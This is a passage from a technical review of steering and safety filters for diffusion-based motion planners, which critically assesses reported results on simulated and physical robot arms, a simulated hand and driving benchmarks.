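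We can't tell from the selected scenes whether the filter causes new collisions elsewhere, and Ku and Lyu give no collision rates for the full sets. But their composite scores are reassuring. The selected scenes make up about 7% of Val14, so raising their score from 0 to 0.59 would add about 0.04 to the overall average. The reported average rose by 0.05, from 0.83 to 0.88, so the filter can't have lowered the other scenes' average score much.

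Much of the benefit may come from correcting speed alone. Even without the tracking controller, PC-Diffuser collided less than a third as often as the best baseline. The predictive controller could steer as well as brake, and in one illustrated scene it swerved into the oncoming lane. Ku and Lyu didn't test a version of PC-Diffuser with free steering, which would have isolated the effect of correcting only speed.

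They attribute the remaining collisions to the simulated traffic, which sometimes surrounds the car and makes a crash unavoidable. They also acknowledge that their method is limited in anticipating how human drivers react, and they suggest barrier functions that account for uncertain predictions. They don't discuss the missing motion term or the unlimited braking, either of which could also cause collisions. Checking whether realistic braking or steering could have prevented each of the seven collisions would help decide between these explanations.

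### Choosing another route before correcting the path

A correction can also keep a path safe by stopping it before it reaches the goal. Zhang, Li and da Silva added obstacles that blocked much of the usual route in three tasks: moving a point in a plane, crossing a maze and planning the path of a robot arm's hand. SafeDiffuser and two similar filters for flow-matching planners kept 98% to 100% of the planned paths safe, but the paths reached the goal in only 0% to 53% of runs.

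Latent Barrier Steering changes the route first. Its planner learns to describe each route by a code of at most four numbers, with similar codes for similar routes. At test time it works as follows:

1. Generate the path for the current code and compute its safety margin, a smooth approximation of the smallest B along the path.
2. Use a barrier quadratic program to change the code so that the margin rises.
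3. After a limited number of such changes, generate the path again and correct any remaining violations with an ordinary path-level filter.

All the planned paths were safe, and 82% to 100% reached the goal. The guarantee comes from step 3. Without it, only 10% to 20% of the paths were safe in the hardest set of tests. Zhang, Li and da Silva also prove that step 2 alone reaches a safe code in finite time if the margin's gradient never gets close to zero while the path is unsafe. That condition fails at any unsafe code from which every small change makes the path less safe. In 84% to 90% of these episodes, the margin was still negative when step 3 took over.

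Picking the best of 64 random codes by safety margin was not an adequate substitute. The corrected paths reached the goal in 36% of runs on the arm task and in none on the other two, probably because the ranking ignored the goal.

The method no longer assumes that a small local repair is enough, but it needs recordings that contain several routes. The guarantee still covers only the planned path, not its execution. For the robot arm, it covers only the path of the hand, so the elbow could still hit something.

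### Searching over controls with a simulator

Liu and colleagues come closer to certifying motion because they search over control sequences and run each candidate through a simulator. The states then follow from the controls, so their planner needs no inverse dynamics model. The simulator can be a black box without gradients. The planner works in three stages:

1. Stop denoising once the plan has settled on one general route, and approximate the remaining uncertainty by a Gaussian distribution over smooth control sequences.
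2. Sample candidates, simulate them and score them. The score penalises distance from the Gaussian's mean, distance from the goal, abrupt controls and any breach of the discrete barrier inequality.
3. Shift the search towards the best candidates, and repeat until the score stops improving.

The barrier inequality is only a heavily weighted penalty here, so a plan can still violate it. Liu and colleagues prove that the result is safe if the ideal plan satisfies the inequality by a margin and the errors from the Gaussian and the search are small enough. The condition becomes very strict for unstable systems. If a disturbance can grow by 10% per time step, it can grow 21-fold over the 32 steps they plan ahead on Hopper. The permitted error shrinks with roughly the square of that growth, to about 1/450.

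In the experiments, the paths stayed clear of the walls on average in all three mazes, and the hopping robot never exceeded its height limit. But the experiments used only five random seeds. If each seed gave one independent run, five runs without a violation would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate as high as 45%. The planner also had access to the simulator's dynamics. On a physical robot, any error in the simulator would weaken the guarantee.

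### The price in smoothness, return and time

Applying projection or barrier functions across denoising steps can make paths longer and more jagged. In Liu and colleagues' large maze, Diffuser's paths averaged 15.7 m, and the three SafeDiffuser variants averaged 16.8, 20.5 and 30.7 m. Liu and colleagues' own planner averaged 9.8 m. Its turns between steps also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.13 radians compared with at least 1.04 for the others, largely because it searches only over smooth control sequences.

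Return fell only slightly where the constraint allowed the usual behaviour to continue. With the joint-speed limit on Hopper, SafeDiffuser earned about 2% less than Diffuser, and Zhang and colleagues' three methods earned about 1% less. With Liu and colleagues' height limit, SafeDiffuser lost 13% and Liu and colleagues' own planner lost 6%. On Swimmer, the primal-dual and augmented Lagrangian methods earned about 50% more than Diffuser and reduced violations.

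Computing time varies even more. At 0.93 seconds per denoising step, SafeDiffuser and projection would need about 19 seconds per action with the 20 steps that Diffuser uses for locomotion. Projection took 0.008 seconds per step in the large maze, where the obstacles have simple shapes. Liu and colleagues found that SafeDiffuser took 1.85 times as long as Diffuser on Hopper, so the extreme slowdown isn't inherent in the method. Their planner took 0.53 times as long as Diffuser when it simulated candidates in parallel, and 1.50 times as long without parallel computation. Latent Barrier Steering takes 0.35 to 4.5 seconds to change the route, but does so only once, before execution starts.

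PC-Diffuser takes five times as long as its base planner and produces two plans per second, so a car at 10 m/s travels 5 m between plans. Correcting only the final plan takes 1.5 times as long as the base planner but raises the collision rate on the selected scenes from 10.29% to 16.91%.

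## What has steering achieved on physical robots and in driving simulation?

Steering has helped simulated robot arms avoid obstacles and a simulated hand reach goals that were missing from its training data, but there is little evidence from physical robots. Only one of four recent manipulation studies gives a success rate on hardware. In that study, a real arm executed 38 guided paths, 30 of which avoided collisions, but no unguided paths for comparison. In driving simulation, guides changed a car's speed and route in individual scenes, but nobody counted how often they worked across a full benchmark.

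### Avoiding obstacles with a simulated arm

The largest comparison with and without a guide comes from GADGET, a planner that generates complete joint paths for robot arms, given the start, the goal and a 3D map of the obstacles. In *A Cross-Environment and Cross-Embodiment Path Planning Framework via a Conditional Diffusion Model*, Ghafarian Tamizi, Honari and colleagues (2025) trained it on 10,000 scenes of spherical obstacles and tested it on new spheres and on bins and shelves, which were not in its training data.

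The guide takes its form from control barrier functions. For each link of the arm and each obstacle, h is their squared distance minus the square of a safety margin. The guide penalises a denoising step that lets h fall too quickly:

max(0, (1 − γ)hⁱ − hⁱ⁻¹)²

As in SafeDiffuser, the limit applies between denoising steps, not between moments of the robot's motion.

| Scenes | Success, no guide | Success, with guide | Waypoints in collision, no guide | Waypoints in collision, with guide |
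|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 79.9% | 95.5% | 13.9% | 8.2% |
| Bins | 85.2% | 92.2% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| Shelves | 74.2% | 80.1% | 6.5% | 5.9% |

Each row covers 1,000 problems, so even the smallest gain in success rate is about three standard errors. The gain is largest among spheres, the kind of obstacle in the training data, although Ghafarian Tamizi and colleagues write that the guide helps particularly in bins and on shelves.

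A problem counts as solved if at least one of 30 sampled paths reaches the goal without a collision. If all problems were equally hard, a 95.5% success rate would require only about 10% of individual paths to be collision-free, so the system needs a reliable collision checker to find them. GADGET's training paths came from Bi-RRT, a conventional planner that grows two trees of motions, one from the start and one from the goal, until they meet. Bi-RRT solved at least 99.9% of the problems in each kind of scene and took 0.22 to 0.37 seconds, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 seconds for guided GADGET. GADGET's advantage is that its paths are 19% to 25% shorter.

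The same trained model also worked on other simulated arms, with success rates of 97.7% and 97.9% on two versions of the Kinova Gen3 and 89.7% on a UR5. Ghafarian Tamizi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the guide, which uses the new arm's geometry. They didn't run the unguided planner on these arms, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

A plain gradient can fail when the obstacles are new. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Constrained Explorative Guidance for Generalization in Diffusion Motion Planning*, compared it with a guide that explores. Both used the same pretrained network. At each denoising step, their method (PCEG) does the following:

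1. Compute the clean estimate of the path.
2. Make 5 to 15 random variations of it and calculate the cost of each, counting collisions and jerky motion.
3. Move the path towards the cheaper variations.
4. Add the usual sampling noise, but replace part of it with smooth noise in the early steps, so that different samples explore different routes.

On a seven-jointed arm, PCEG succeeded with 93.0% of 300 random seeds, compared with 59.3% for the plain gradient. Success again means at least one collision-free path in a batch. In three two-dimensional tasks, PCEG's success rate was between 4 and 21 percentage points higher. Most of the gain on the arm came from exploration, since PCEG reached 88.3% without the smooth noise. Kim and colleagues include no unguided run, so their results show that PCEG outperforms the plain gradient, but not how much either method improves on an unguided planner.

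They also tried applying random search to finished paths instead of during sampling. On the arm, this raised the plain method's success rate to 81.3% and left fewer waypoints in collision than PCEG did (2.6% against 6.4%), but the paths were longer and less smooth.

### Obstacles that move

*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) guides each denoising step with two gradients, one from a barrier function and one from a Lyapunov function, which here is the squared distance to the goal and should shrink over time. In the second half of denoising, it also projects the guided plan onto a nearby one that satisfies the dynamics and avoids the obstacles. The projection uses model predictive control (MPC), which solves a constrained optimisation problem over the next several controls.

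The simulated tests used a Franka arm in one scenario with fixed obstacles and three with obstacles moving in circles. The first number in each cell is the share of runs that reached the goal and met every safety constraint. The second is the share that reached the goal without a collision, whether or not they met the other constraints.

| Planner | Fixed | Moving, 1 | Moving, 2 | Moving, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
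| Diffuser | 5% / 65% | 20% / 40% | 17.5% / 32.5% | 32.5% / 45% |
| Guides only (CoBL) | 5% / 100% | 10% / 85% | 77.5% / 92.5% | 80% / 85% |
| Projection only (DPCC-C) | 90% / 90% | 75% / 85% | 45% / 60% | 42.5% / 42.5% |
| Guides and projection (D-SafeMPC) | 80% / 80% | 100% / 100% | 87.5% / 87.5% | 92.5% / 92.5% |

With guides alone, the arm always reached the goal among fixed obstacles but almost always broke another constraint. With D-SafeMPC, every run that reached the goal also met all the constraints. The guides seem to help the projection most when obstacles move. Sayar and colleagues explain that MPC can run out of time to find a feasible plan if it starts from a poor one.

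The size of this benefit is uncertain, because each planner had only 20 evaluations per scenario. Twenty runs without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 14%. DPCC-C is also only one of six projection planners in the comparison. D-SafeMPC beats the best of the six in all three moving scenarios, by 18 to 28 points, but 20 evaluations are too few to firmly establish a lead of that size in any one scenario. The planner is also given every obstacle's future positions, whereas a robot working near people would have to predict their movements.

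### From the simulator to a physical arm

Ghafarian Tamizi and colleagues tested GADGET on a real Kinova Gen3 arm, using the model trained on a simulated Franka. A camera on the arm scanned the workspace, and software built a 3D copy of it. They sampled 50 guided paths, and 38 succeeded in the copy. The real arm then executed those 38, and 30 avoided the obstacles.

That is a success rate of 79%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 89% if the runs are independent. All the paths belong to one task in one workspace, so the interval doesn't apply to other scenes. The eight collisions happened on paths that had already passed a check in simulation, and Ghafarian Tamizi and colleagues suspect errors in the 3D copy. If they are right, a better guide using the same copy would not have prevented the collisions, but a larger safety margin might have. In simulation, larger margins generally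 increased both success and clearance but made the paths longer. The team didn't repeat this test on the real arm.

Kim and colleagues added a check between planning and hardware. They built a copy of a real shelf with an obstacle in front of it, ran each planner with ten random seeds, and tested the resulting paths in a separate simulator.

| Planner | Found a collision-free path | Also succeeded in the simulator |
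|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimiser (GPMP) | 40% | 0% |
| Plain gradient guidance | 20% | 0% |
| Evolutionary search with diffusion | 40% | 10% |
| PCEG | 70% | 60% |
| PCEG, faster version | 100% | 100% |

The planner's own collision check passed too many paths for most methods. PCEG clearly did better than the plain gradient, but ten seeds are too few to rank its two versions. The faster version explores fewer variations and takes fewer denoising steps, and it did worse than the full version in the larger simulated tests. For the hardware test, Kim and colleagues chose each method's lowest-cost path that had passed in the simulator. A real Franka arm followed PCEG's paths without hitting the shelf or the obstacle. This agrees with the simulation, but one selected path per method isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

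Sayar and colleagues also ran D-SafeMPC on a physical Franka arm, with only fixed obstacles. They don't report the number of runs or a success rate. To keep control errors small, they set the robot's dynamics factor to 0.05, which makes it move very slowly. The experiment shows that the arm can follow a planned path, but it is weak evidence that the plans are feasible at normal speed. The results with moving obstacles, where the guides seemed most useful, come only from simulation.

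None of the three studies reports a hardware success rate for an unsteered planner, so only the simulated comparisons measure the effect of steering.

### New goals for a simulated hand

A reward gradient can produce impossible plans when the robot must move an object, such as a door, rather than only change its own path to avoid an obstacle. If the plan includes the door's angle, the gradient of a reward for reaching the target angle can change that entry directly, so the door swings open in the plan before the hand arrives. Liang, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *DexHandDiff*, call such plans "ghost states".

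The planner generates states and actions together and changes the guide when the hand makes contact. Before contact, the guide pulls the palm towards the handle. After contact, it steers the hand and door together towards the target angle and limits how far the door can move in one time step. In both phases, a learned dynamics model penalises actions that would not lead to the planned states.

Liang and colleagues trained a planner on recordings of a simulated 24-joint hand opening a door to 90°, then tested it with targets of 30°, 50°, 70° and 90°. The table gives the average success rate over the four targets.

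| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| No guide | 24.1% |
| Goal gradient | 27.5% |
| Goal gradient, dynamics model, states and actions together | 31.7% |
| All of these, with separate guides before and after contact | 67.5% |

The unguided result is about what a planner would average if it always opened the door to 90°, regardless of the target. The plain goal gradient hardly improved on this, even with the dynamics model added. Success more than doubled only when the guide accounted for the fact that contact comes before the door moves.

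The results for individual targets show that the guide can conflict with the prior. At 70°, 14 of 30 attempts failed, and in eight of those the hand opened the door to 90°, as in the recordings. Liang and colleagues suggest that learned behaviour overrides the guide when the target is close to the trained one. The guide may also reduce success when it isn't needed. At 90°, success was 96.7% without the extra guidance and 90.0% with it, although this difference of two attempts in 30 could be chance. At 110°, only 26.7% of attempts succeeded. The planner had no recordings of a door at that angle, since a door opening to 90° passes through only the smaller angles.

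In the other tasks too, the benefit was mostly limited to altered goals. Liang and colleagues compared their planner with classifier-free planners across five tasks, including turning a pen and hammering a nail. On the trained goals, their planner averaged 84.0% and the classifier-free planners averaged 78.7%. On the altered goals, their planner averaged 57.3% and the classifier-free planners 37.3%.

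Liang and colleagues needed about 20 rounds of trial and error to write such guides by hand, and about five when a language model wrote the code. With the generated guides, success fell from 70.0% to 40.0% on the 30° door and from 40.0% to 26.7% on the pen. Only the hammer result stayed close, at 43.3% against 46.7%. Liang and colleagues nevertheless say that the generated guides maintain performance. All these tests took place in simulation, where the planner receives the exact positions of the hand and the object, and they leave real sensors to future work.

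### Driving preferences

In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) steered their model, Diffusion Planner, toward four preferences: keeping to a target speed, limiting jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable part of the road. The model generates the car's path for the next eight seconds together with predictions for nearby vehicles. The guides for these preferences act on the clean estimate, need no training and can be combined.

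The evidence consists of individual scenes. To test the speed guide, Zheng and colleagues hid the speed limits from the model, which made it drive more slowly. When they set a target between 10 and 14 m/s, the car's speed closely matched that range. In another scene with the collision guide on, adding the comfort guide reduced jerk. For collisions and road boundaries, they show scenes in which the unguided car had a safety incident and the guided car did not.

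Combining guides can be necessary. In one scene, the car with only the collision guide left the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. With the drivable-area guide added, it avoided the vehicle and stayed on the road. A single chosen scene can't show how often adding the two gradients works, or how often the guides cause a new fault.

The benchmark results don't answer this question either, because Zheng and colleagues give no Val14 scores with guidance. Without guidance, their planner scores 89.87 out of 100 when other vehicles replay their recorded movements and 82.80 when they react to the car. The closest figure to a rate comes from Ku and Lyu's test of PC-Diffuser, in which a classifier-guided planner still collided in 74% of scenes selected because the unguided planner had collided in them.

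Two of the printed guide formulas need correcting before use. The comfort formula penalises jerk below the limit and ignores jerk above it, the reverse of what the text describes. The speed formula pulls the car's speed towards the middle of the target range even when it is already within that range. Zheng and colleagues' practical advice is more useful. They recommend that a guide produce gradients only where they are needed, such as near a collision.

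They also collected 200 hours of data from a real delivery vehicle, but used it for training and simulated tests and did not test the guides on the road. They acknowledge that the path a controller drives can differ from the planned one, and that the planner handles large sideways movements poorly, which are rare in its recordings. A guide for a sudden lane change would therefore steer the planner toward movements that are unlikely under its prior.

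### Steering pretrained robot policies

A robot policy usually generates the next short sequence of actions instead of a complete plan, but an engineer can steer its sampling in much the same way. In Inference-Time Policy Steering, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues, a person provides the guidance. *Self-Guided Action Diffusion* (2025) lists the person's possible inputs as sketched paths, target points and physical corrections, and describes the method's aim as following the user's intent while staying on the data manifold. DynaGuide, described earlier, steers with a learned dynamics model instead.

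Both methods have to balance the guide against the policy's learned behavior. *RoboPrompt* (2026) lets the engineer adjust this balance. It converts brief human input into a rough draft of the actions, which the policy then refines by denoising. The engineer chooses the noise level at which denoising starts, and a higher level lets the policy change the draft more.

Other successors still steer with gradients but get them from a different source. *VLS* (2026) uses models that interpret images and text to guide a policy in situations outside the policy's training data, and was tested in simulation and on real robots. *PPGuide* (2026) steers by gradient without needing a world model or a reward at every time step.

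Some recent methods avoid reward gradients on the actions. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) samples five action sequences and executes the one that best matches a path proposed by a vision-language model, while keeping the robot's control rate at 15 Hz. *SteerAct* (2026) edits a feature inside the policy's network and uses that feature's recent activity to decide when to intervene. Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*, search for a starting noise that leads the policy to acceptable actions. They report that this works better than best-of-N selection, in both success and constraint satisfaction, and compares favourably with gradient guidance while taking less computing time. Because the policy produces every action, the search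 may be less likely to create actions that the policy would never generate. It can still find noise unlike any the policy normally receives, so they penalise such noise.

*Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) argues that steering within a policy's own distribution can handle only preferences that are approximately differentiable. This is a fair criticism of gradient guidance but not of selection, which needs no gradient. Both methods still require someone to turn the preference into a score.
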